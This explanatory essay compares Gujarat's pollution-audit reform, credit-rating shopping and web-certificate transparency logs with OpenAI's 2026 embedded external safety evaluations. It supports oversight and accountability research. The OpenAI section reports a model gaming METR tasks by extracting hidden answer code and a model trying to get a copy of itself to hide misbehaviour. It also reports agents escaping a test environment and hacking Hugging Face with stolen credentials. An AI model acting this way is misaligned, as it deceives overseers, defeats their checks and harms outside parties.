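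The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors under the new system still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the engineers found.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the engineers' readings did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had cut pollution only enough to comply because cutting it further costs money. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors seem to have written down a safe number without measuring, so a clean plant couldn't use its audit to show that it was much cleaner than its neighbours.

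Plants knew when auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day, which might explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. The gap shrank to 5 points under the reformed system, even though its visits were also scheduled. Plants had at least as much reason to clean up for those visits, because the auditors had more reason to measure properly.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reform. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

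### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform, a 28% fall according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the measured improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

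A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for some of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the uncapped figure is right, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also bad.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cut pollution most had been so far over the limits that they could improve a great deal and still exceed them. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits thus mainly changed the behaviour of plants that risked a serious penalty.

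The reform also did not lead more plants to submit their audits. Between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed no report in a given year, usually claiming that the rules didn't apply to them. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were more likely not to file under the old system, which would limit how much better auditors could help.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The 473 plants were too few to split into enough groups to test each part separately. The researchers have some weaker evidence about individual parts.

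Pay for accuracy is the easiest part of the reform to examine because it began a year after the rest. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported under the reform jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. Reported pollution had drifted down during the first year. Duflo and colleagues attribute that decline to plants polluting less, but auditors may also have become careless when they saw no penalty for errors. The jump suggests that the bonus helped, although anything else that changed for those plants at the start of 2010 could have caused it.

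Checking by itself may also have improved accuracy, though the evidence is tentative. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had previously expected no checks.

Higher pay made honest work affordable, but on its own it would probably have done little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees in travel, sampling and laboratory fees, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about money and did not fear being caught would have taken the raise and kept inventing numbers.

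The parts of the package also make one another more effective, so adopting half of them may not deliver half of the benefit. When auditors are assigned at random but negotiate their fees, plants can still reward a favorable report. A reputation for leniency still helps auditors win work if plants choose them, even when engineers check their work.

### Shopping for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Skreta and Veldkamp quote Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's, as saying that banks pay only if they get the rating they want. Otherwise a bank can adjust the deal or try another agency, which is known as ratings shopping.

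Gujarat's auditors misreported the pollution they were supposed to measure. In Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), by contrast, every agency gives an honest estimate, but published ratings are still too high because the issuer sees several and publishes only the best.

Complexity makes this worse because agencies disagree more about assets that are hard to value. Suppose investors take ratings at face value and a second rating costs an issuer $1 per $100 of bonds. On average, the higher of two equally good estimates exceeds the true value by 0.56 times the typical error, as with two variants on Arena. If the typical error is $1, shopping gains the issuer $0.56, which is less than the fee. For a complicated bundle of mortgages with a typical error of $5, it gains $2.80. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings became inflated only shortly before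 the 2008 financial crisis, even though issuers had paid for them since the 1970s.

More competition between rating agencies doesn't help, since it gives issuers more ratings to choose from. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) finds that when issuers can shop for ratings, two competing agencies can be worse for investors than a monopoly. It recommends that issuers pay before they learn the rating and that every rating be made public. Paying first resembles Gujarat's flat fee, because the agency gets its money even if the issuer dislikes the rating. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment, but unless issuers must disclose every rating, they can still pay for two and publish only the better one.

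Investors could pay for ratings instead. Skreta and Veldkamp find that this reduces the bias but could cause the market for information to collapse, presumably because each investor would rather let someone else pay.

Checking the raters' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, wouldn't expose this kind of ratings shopping, because each rating is an honest opinion. Either assigning the rater or publishing all the ratings would prevent it. AI models are at least as hard to judge as mortgage bundles. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores on AI research tasks suggests that a developer could change its results a great deal by choosing its evaluators, without anyone lying.

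### What Gujarat kept

In 2012, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and independent checks of auditors' work, but they needed the High Court's permission and didn't start until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. According to J-PAL, plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that Gujarat was still assigning auditors at random that year.

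The independent checks had not begun by 2019. Officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending someone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later.

The blogger gulzar05 (2017) had predicted something like this in *The plumbing of third party audits*, arguing that auditing the auditors demands too much of a weak public agency and that the researchers should have tested a simpler system. This is a good criticism, since Gujarat ended up with a system that the experiment hadn't tested. But gulzar05 is less convincing in calling the results obvious. Everyone suspected that the old audits were unreliable, but nobody had measured how unreliable, or shown that the same auditors would report honestly on different terms. Cost alone also doesn't seem a good reason to drop the checks, since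 Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the whole reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits the government, later reviewed 26 of Gujarat's audit reports from 2017 to 2019. The CAG's *Other important issues* (2022) says that the auditors' air readings didn't match those from the regulator's inspections and automatic monitors. It also criticises the regulator for keeping the reports from the public, and concludes that the scheme's purpose "is defeated". These findings don't prove that auditors had gone back to inventing numbers. The CAG doesn't say how large the mismatches were or whether the auditors' readings were too high or too low, and many of the plants were power stations and refineries, whereas most of those in the experiment were textile plants. But random checks would have shown whether the auditors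 were at fault.

Other states were slower to act. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) offered to exempt medium-risk plants from routine inspections if they submitted an audit by a randomly chosen auditor. The audits would have replaced inspections, whereas Gujarat used both. 3ie found in 2019 that Odisha hadn't carried out the plan.

National rules followed in August 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). They require random assignment of auditors but also let auditors accept audits assigned by a company, and don't explain how the two provisions fit together. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can hire auditors to check their own compliance. The rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit, but leave fees to later guidelines and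 don't provide for random re-measurement. They also treat unauthorised disclosure of a company's information as misconduct, which could keep the public from seeing audit results.

Under the rules, if an auditor and a government official disagree about a plant, the official's report prevails. This could deter false reports if officials visited plants often, but 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025.

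## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI in 2026

Gujarat's reform stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, but OpenAI still chooses the outsiders who examine its models. In 2026, it agreed to let some of them work inside the company, where they might find evidence that a system card leaves out. How much the public learns depends on the terms of their access and publication, because a developer that controls what evaluators see and publish can make their reports as incomplete as its own.

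### The contracts in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with evaluators who test models before release. Under one contract, an evaluator could publish its research only after OpenAI approved it in writing. OpenAI said it reviewed these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts defined both the evaluator's findings and the contract terms as confidential, so an evaluator needed permission to disclose either.

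The contract also made results from "non-public models" confidential, defining these as models that OpenAI had not released by the date the evaluator wanted to publish. This mostly delays publication for a model that is about to go on sale, but if OpenAI only ever uses a model internally, the evaluator may never be able to publish.

OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and it said that payment never depended on the results.

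### METR's evaluation in June

In June 2026, the outside evaluator METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions, and to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its written answers to a METR questionnaire about key safety claims.

METR's main test estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

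| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. A developer testing its own model could have published only the first, with an accurate description of its method, and most readers would not have known the other two existed.

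METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the most serious level of self-improvement ability in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluator can't easily check whether OpenAI shared every important score, though it may well have done so.

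OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported them. But it warned that later models that seem better behaved may only have learned to avoid detection, and that nobody can rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

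METR's post opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. METR says both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

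A company's right to remove parts of a report matters more to readers of a reassuring report than a right to block all of it. If OpenAI could only publish or suppress the entire text, a favourable report would have appeared with or without that right, and readers could take it at face value. When a company can remove individual conclusions, the cuts may have made the published report more favourable. METR's account of the review makes this unlikely for Sol, but readers have to trust that account.

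### Promises of employee-like access

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and that METR released a detailed report in late August.

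Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo says that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that these risks depend on the company's controls as well as on the model.

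In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Outsiders tried to define what the promises should mean. On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask companies to give evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, and to let them publish their findings and evidence after a short, limited redaction process. OpenAI published its own priorities and principles a few days later. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), these include time for the company to fix what evaluators find before the findings are published.

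Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that OpenAI's tests were too easy, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker much.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News reported the company's initial explanation in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On October 9, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few other details.

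Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Chan, Korbak said he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They say that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. They say board members and senior executives knew that Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. According to the letter, Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. The letter says Wang then accidentally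 opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

The two sides haven't published enough for outsiders to tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could make embedded assessments less informative. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. An employee who fears being fired for saying too much will probably say less, and the evaluators may never find out what was left out.

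Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also make it easier for OpenAI to show that an employee had broken one.

### The November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. They have quite different tasks.

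Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

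Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect problems such as deception. This work is the most directly relevant to selective disclosure, because Transluce will check tests that the developer chose. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the work will last six weeks from early December and cover only selected evaluations.

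Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Goodfire may still do useful work, but it seems to be more a consultant to OpenAI than an auditor.

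Apollo and Transluce have said the most about their terms. The table compares their terms, and what is known of METR's, with the conditions in the open letter.

| | November agreements | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Apollo has four agreed questions; METR sets priorities within one training run; Transluce reviews selected evaluations | Several evaluators across the main areas of risk |
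| Evaluators' staff | OpenAI must approve Transluce's | Independent organisations; no rule on individual staff |
| Payment | METR and Transluce take none | None that depends on the findings |
| Requests for more access | OpenAI decides; Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused | Access equal to that of highly privileged employees |
| Talking to employees | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement before substantive talks with anyone not pre-approved | Candid one-on-one talks with relevant staff |
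| Publishing what employees say | Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof | Findings and evidence public, apart from limited redactions |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information and Transluce to remove anything non-public | Brief, and only to protect a few interests such as security and privacy |
| Internal-only models | Transluce cannot publish results about them | No exception |
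| Reporting the limits | Apollo and Transluce may explain how limits affected their conclusions | Evaluators disclose their access and terms |

Transluce says it does not have anything comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He is still glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to choose any.

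### Who the evaluators are and who pays

OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people working among a company's most valuable secrets. But OpenAI could also use it to keep out a persistent critic, and the public would probably not hear about it unless Transluce said so.

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and computing, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace.

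Working for free removes the most obvious incentive to please a client, but evaluators also want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, and a harsh report could put that assessment at risk. Gujarat dealt with this problem by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for a milder safeguard, funding that evaluators can count on even when their findings are unflattering.

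### Which employees can talk

Some critics think the limits on talking to staff are the most serious. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

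A company that chooses which employees evaluators interview can hide a problem without anyone lying. Suppose 200 people work on a model, ten of them know about an embarrassing test, and evaluators can interview 20. Choosing the 20 at random gives the evaluators about a 66% chance of interviewing at least one of the ten, but a company that picks the interviewees can reduce that chance to zero. It may even do this by accident, because managers tend to recommend people who are proud of their work.

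According to NPR, OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. That should help evaluators who already know whom to ask for.

If an employee tells Apollo that a test went badly, the rule on official statements lets Apollo publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

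This has some advantages over quoting employees. Employees can misremember, and an official statement has the company's reputation behind it. However, evaluators may be unable to prove the facts that employees are most useful for revealing, such as that OpenAI planned a test and then dropped it. The company would then have something close to a veto over those facts, though it could not use it in complete silence.

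### Redactions and models that stay inside

Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful, but OpenAI may still ask to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. A report could therefore say that training seems to reward deception without showing the examples that persuaded Apollo, and readers would have to trust Apollo's judgment.

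The restriction on Transluce seems more worrying. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about any such model. If that model deceived its users far more than the public ones do, Transluce could publish a complete and accurate account of the public models and still leave readers with too favourable a view of the models OpenAI is running.

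The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so someone other than OpenAI's managers would learn of a bad result. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to the committee. The committee could then act on a bad result, but people outside OpenAI would have no easy way to tell whether it had.

### The right to report what is missing

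The best part of the agreements is probably that Apollo and Transluce can describe the limits on their own work. In Dye's model, sellers can hide bad evidence because buyers don't know whether the sellers have any evidence. When Transluce reports that it asked for certain records and OpenAI refused, readers know there were records to withhold and can be suspicious of the refusal.

A company may still have innocent reasons to refuse a request, because some records contain customers' data and others may take too long to prepare for a six-week visit. A count of refusals alone could make a careful company look secretive, so readers will also need the reason for each refusal and its effect on the conclusions. Transluce has promised to report that effect as well as the request.

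This right cannot reveal gaps that the evaluators haven't noticed. If they have never heard of a test, they won't request its results, and OpenAI won't have to refuse. A complete index of OpenAI's internal evaluations would help a great deal, even if it contained only names and dates. Evaluators could choose what to examine from the full list and report how many of the listed evaluations they had seen.

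### Apollo's complaint in December

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed its work. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

In its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI promised Apollo access in the first stage to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". The plural "models" supports Apollo's position, but "selected" lets OpenAI argue otherwise. OpenAI may also intend to widen the scope in the second stage. METR's alignment assessment also begins with a single training run, so narrow access isn't necessarily a breach.

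Having records from only one part of one model's training would still be a serious problem for Apollo. The records might help answer whether training encourages subversion, but they would provide very little evidence about whether models have attempted it during internal use, which was another of the four questions. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale think Apollo could be unable to reach a definitive finding.

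A developer could benefit from an inconclusive report. The developer could say that outside evaluators had spent four months in its offices, and few customers would read far enough to learn that the evaluators hadn't been able to answer the question. Because Apollo kept the right to discuss the conditions it worked under, it could raise the problem while there was still time to fix it. Under the 2025 contract terms, it might have needed OpenAI's permission to do so.

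### How far the pilots fall short

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends continuous assessments in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, with detailed public reports at least every three months. GovAI says the assessments should cover at least how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots cover alignment fairly well and monitoring to some extent, but none of the four organisations focuses mainly on security controls and permissions. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are also far from continuous assessment.

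Continuous access would make it harder for a developer to arrange its work around an evaluation visit. A developer that knows when evaluators will leave can postpone a worrying test until they are gone. If they never leave, it can't keep postponing the test, although it could still hide it from them.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. OpenAI's pilots belong near the bottom of this scale because they last a fixed time, OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, and the evaluators cannot confirm that they know about every relevant system. Labeling each report with its assurance level would be useful, because "independently assessed" could otherwise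 describe anything from a week of prompts to years of unrestricted access.

AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. METR and Transluce adopted it early, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of the OpenAI pilot. If every evaluator described its access and independence under the same headings, readers could compare reports and notice when one left a heading blank. The conditions themselves could still be poor, since an evaluator could fill in every heading accurately and report that the company had refused nearly everything.

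### Evidence the public can use

Giving an evaluator more access doesn't automatically give the public more evidence. An evaluator could see every record in the company, verify every claim, and then publish only a paragraph saying it found no problems. That paragraph would be some evidence if the evaluator had a good reputation, but nobody else could check the reasoning, and people who distrusted the evaluator would learn almost nothing. Transluce accepts that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency.

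Publishing everything, however, would make some access impossible, because OpenAI has to protect customers' private data and a detailed description of its monitoring could help a model or a criminal evade it. METR, which has more reason than most to object to a developer's review, thinks it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. It also sees value in developers sharing technical details with evaluators in confidence.

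However, security concerns justify restricting what evaluators take out of the building more than restricting what they see inside it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that embedding can provide deeper access under stronger security controls. OpenAI can give evaluators its own locked-down computers, log what they open and stop them from copying files. Those protections make it harder to justify withholding Slack messages about a safety test from people who already have access to an unreleased model.

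A public report could also safely state what share of OpenAI's internal evaluations Transluce saw, or how many of Apollo's requests OpenAI turned down.

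## Web certificates and public logs

Evaluators inside OpenAI can't confirm that they know about every test the company has run. Browser makers once had a similar problem with web certificates, the digital documents that show a browser it has reached the right website. Only the companies that issued certificates could know how many existed, and sometimes even they didn't know. Engineers have since built public logs that cover nearly every certificate a modern browser will accept.

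A certificate ties a website's name to a cryptographic key. When someone visits their bank's site, the site sends its certificate and proves it holds the matching secret key. This stops a criminal who controls a café's wifi from posing as the bank. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site, and each browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

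The weakness is that any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any site. Even if a bank chooses its own authority carefully, a criminal who breaks into a different one can get a certificate in the bank's name.

### The DigiNotar break-in

In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue false certificates. According to Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, the intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17 and issued the first one on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19 and had revoked 332 false certificates by July 27. It then thought it had contained the break-in.

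But it had missed a certificate for Google's sites. In August, attackers used this certificate to intercept traffic meant for Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, says the first known public mention came from a user in Iran, who posted on a Google forum after seeing a warning in the Chrome browser. Chrome could detect the problem because Google, which makes the browser, had built in a list of the authorities it used for its own sites. Visitors to most other sites would have seen no warning.

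DigiNotar had no record of the Google certificate. It stored its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore couldn't treat a lack of suspicious entries as a sign that nothing had happened. They identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. Because false certificates might look just like real ones, industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate from the affected systems and required software makers to stop trusting those systems.

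An AI developer's own test records have the same weakness. A gap in them tells an auditor little unless somebody else has a copy.

### Hashes and commitments

The public logs rely on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share a hash.

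A hash can serve as a cryptographic commitment, a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it, so that others can check the data later. Suppose a football fan wants to prove on Sunday that they predicted Saturday's score. They publish a hash of the prediction on Friday and the prediction itself on Sunday, and anyone can check that the two match. If the fan hashed only "2–1", friends could hash every likely score on Friday and find the match. To prevent this, the fan adds a long random string to the prediction before hashing it, then reveals both on Sunday.

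The commitment stops the fan from changing the prediction, but the fan can still commit to ten different scores and reveal only the one that came true. To catch that, the friends need a list of every commitment the fan made.

### A hash tree with eight entries

Logs use a hash tree so that anyone can check one certificate without downloading all of them, which would be necessary if a log published only a single hash of its whole list. The operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing with the results until one hash is left, called the root.

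Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule for combining two numbers: multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add them, and keep the last two digits. Eight certificates, A to H, then give this tree:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | A 12, B 85, C 40, D 67, E 27, F 91, G 58, H 35 |
| Pairs | AB 31, CD 89, EF 18, GH 19 |
| Fours | ABCD 16, EFGH 87 |
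| Root | 57 |

For example, 3 × 12 + 7 × 85 = 631, which leaves 31 for AB. The operator signs the root, 57, and publishes it.

Suppose a reader has certificate F and wants proof that it is in the log. The operator sends three hashes: 27 (for E), 19 (for GH) and 16 (for ABCD). The reader combines 27 with F's own 91 to get 18, then 18 with 19 to get 87, then 16 with 87 to get 57. This matches the published root, so F is in the log. A different certificate with a hash of 92 would give 04 instead. A forger could easily find other numbers that produce the published root under the toy rule, but could not do so with a real hash function.

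The operator can also prove that a later log extends an earlier one, which makes the log append-only. Yesterday the log had only A to F, and its root was 74. Today the operator sends the reader the hashes 16, 18 and 19. The reader combines 16 and 18 to get yesterday's root, 74. Combining 18 with 19 gives 87, and combining 16 with 87 gives today's root, 57. Both roots depend on the same 16 and 18, so the first six entries haven't changed. If the operator had deleted C, it could not find hashes that led to both roots.

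The proofs stay short because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof that an entry is included. For a log of a billion entries, that proof needs about 30 hashes, since $2^{30}$ is just over a billion. At the usual 32 bytes each, they take up less than a kilobyte. Proving that such a log extends an earlier one takes at most 31 hashes, by the formula in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*.

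### From authority to browser

The scheme that uses these trees is called Certificate Transparency, and its first specification dates from June 2013. agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The authority drafts a precertificate, which contains the details of the certificate it plans to issue.
2. It submits the precertificate to several logs.
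3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a receipt for the submission.
4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate.
5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks for timestamps from enough recognised logs. If there are too few, it shows an error page.

The logs don't check whether a site's owner asked for the certificate, so monitors download new entries and look for suspicious ones. Site owners are the most likely to know whether a certificate is genuine, and they can use a monitoring service to get an alert about each new one in their site's name. If DigiNotar's false certificate had gone into such a log, Google could have found it within about a day instead of seven weeks. Small businesses that don't use a monitor benefit less.

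Monitors need log entries they can read. A log of bare hashes would keep site names private, but site owners couldn't search it for certificates they hadn't requested. Some companies dislike having their certificates made public because a certificate can reveal, for example, the name of an unannounced product. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, advises these companies to use private certificates, which browsers don't trust by default.

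### A log with two histories

The proofs show that a log has only grown, but not that everyone sees the same log. A dishonest operator could show its victims a tree containing a false certificate and show monitors another tree without it. Each tree would pass every check described above. Laurie and colleagues warn of this and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

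Two readers could expose the operator by comparing roots. If one had a signed root of 57 for the eight-entry log and the other had 41, the signatures would prove the operator had cheated. Getting readers to compare roots is difficult because a browser that reports which certificates it has seen also reveals which sites its user visits.

Chrome also requires timestamps from logs run by at least two different operators, so an attacker would usually have to corrupt both. It used to require that one of the logs be Google's own. Ristić (2022) reports in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* that this rule ended in April 2022, after Chrome had begun checking for itself that logs honoured their timestamps. Google also runs a program that checks whether logs include the certificates they should and whether their trees are consistent (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT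 Logs*). These measures make a split log much riskier for its operator, but the public still has to trust Google to do much of the checking.

### What the logs caught at Symantec

On September 14, 2015, the security company Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the public logs, which Chrome had required since January for certificates with the most thorough identity checks (Google, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, 2015). Symantec said the precertificate came from an internal test.

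Symantec investigated and reported 23 such test certificates. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, says Google then found several more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Symantec may have undercounted at first through incompetence, since it seemed unable to determine the scale of the problem. The logs allowed outsiders to show that the count was wrong without having to prove why.

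Google made Symantec log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, the founder of a company that monitors the logs, found more than 100 wrongly issued certificates, according to SecurityWeek's *Symantec Revokes Wrongly Issued Certificates*. This led investigators to CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec let issue certificates on its behalf. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* reports a total of 127 confirmed cases at CrossCert.

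Symantec had relied on yearly audits to supervise its partners. CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017. Another partner had used an unlicensed auditor. Symantec also split its own 2016 audit into two periods. The first report listed many of the previous year's problems again, and the second was mostly clean. Mozilla suspects Symantec did this to avoid a critical report covering the whole year.

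The audits still had some value, because Symantec's 2015 reports disclosed the test certificates and said that unauthorised employees could issue certificates. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, admits that it didn't object when it received the reports.

*Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) set out how Chrome would stop accepting certificates from Symantec's old systems in stages, ending in October 2018. Mozilla planned a similar schedule. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

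### The logs in 2026

The original log design has become too expensive. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Aas (2025) says in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that these logs cost Let's Encrypt nearly a million dollars a year in cloud services.

The old design also lets a log issue a timestamp immediately as a promise to add the certificate later, usually within 24 hours. Several important logs have missed this deadline, and browsers may stop trusting a log that does.

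Laurie and colleagues' 2021 specification formally replaced the original, but a post on agwa.name calls it "dead-on-arrival", partly because it wasn't compatible with existing systems. The industry is instead moving to the Static CT API, which Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023. It keeps the hash tree but publishes it as fixed files, which are cheap to store and copy. The log adds each certificate before it returns the timestamp, so the timestamp is no longer a promise to add the certificate later.

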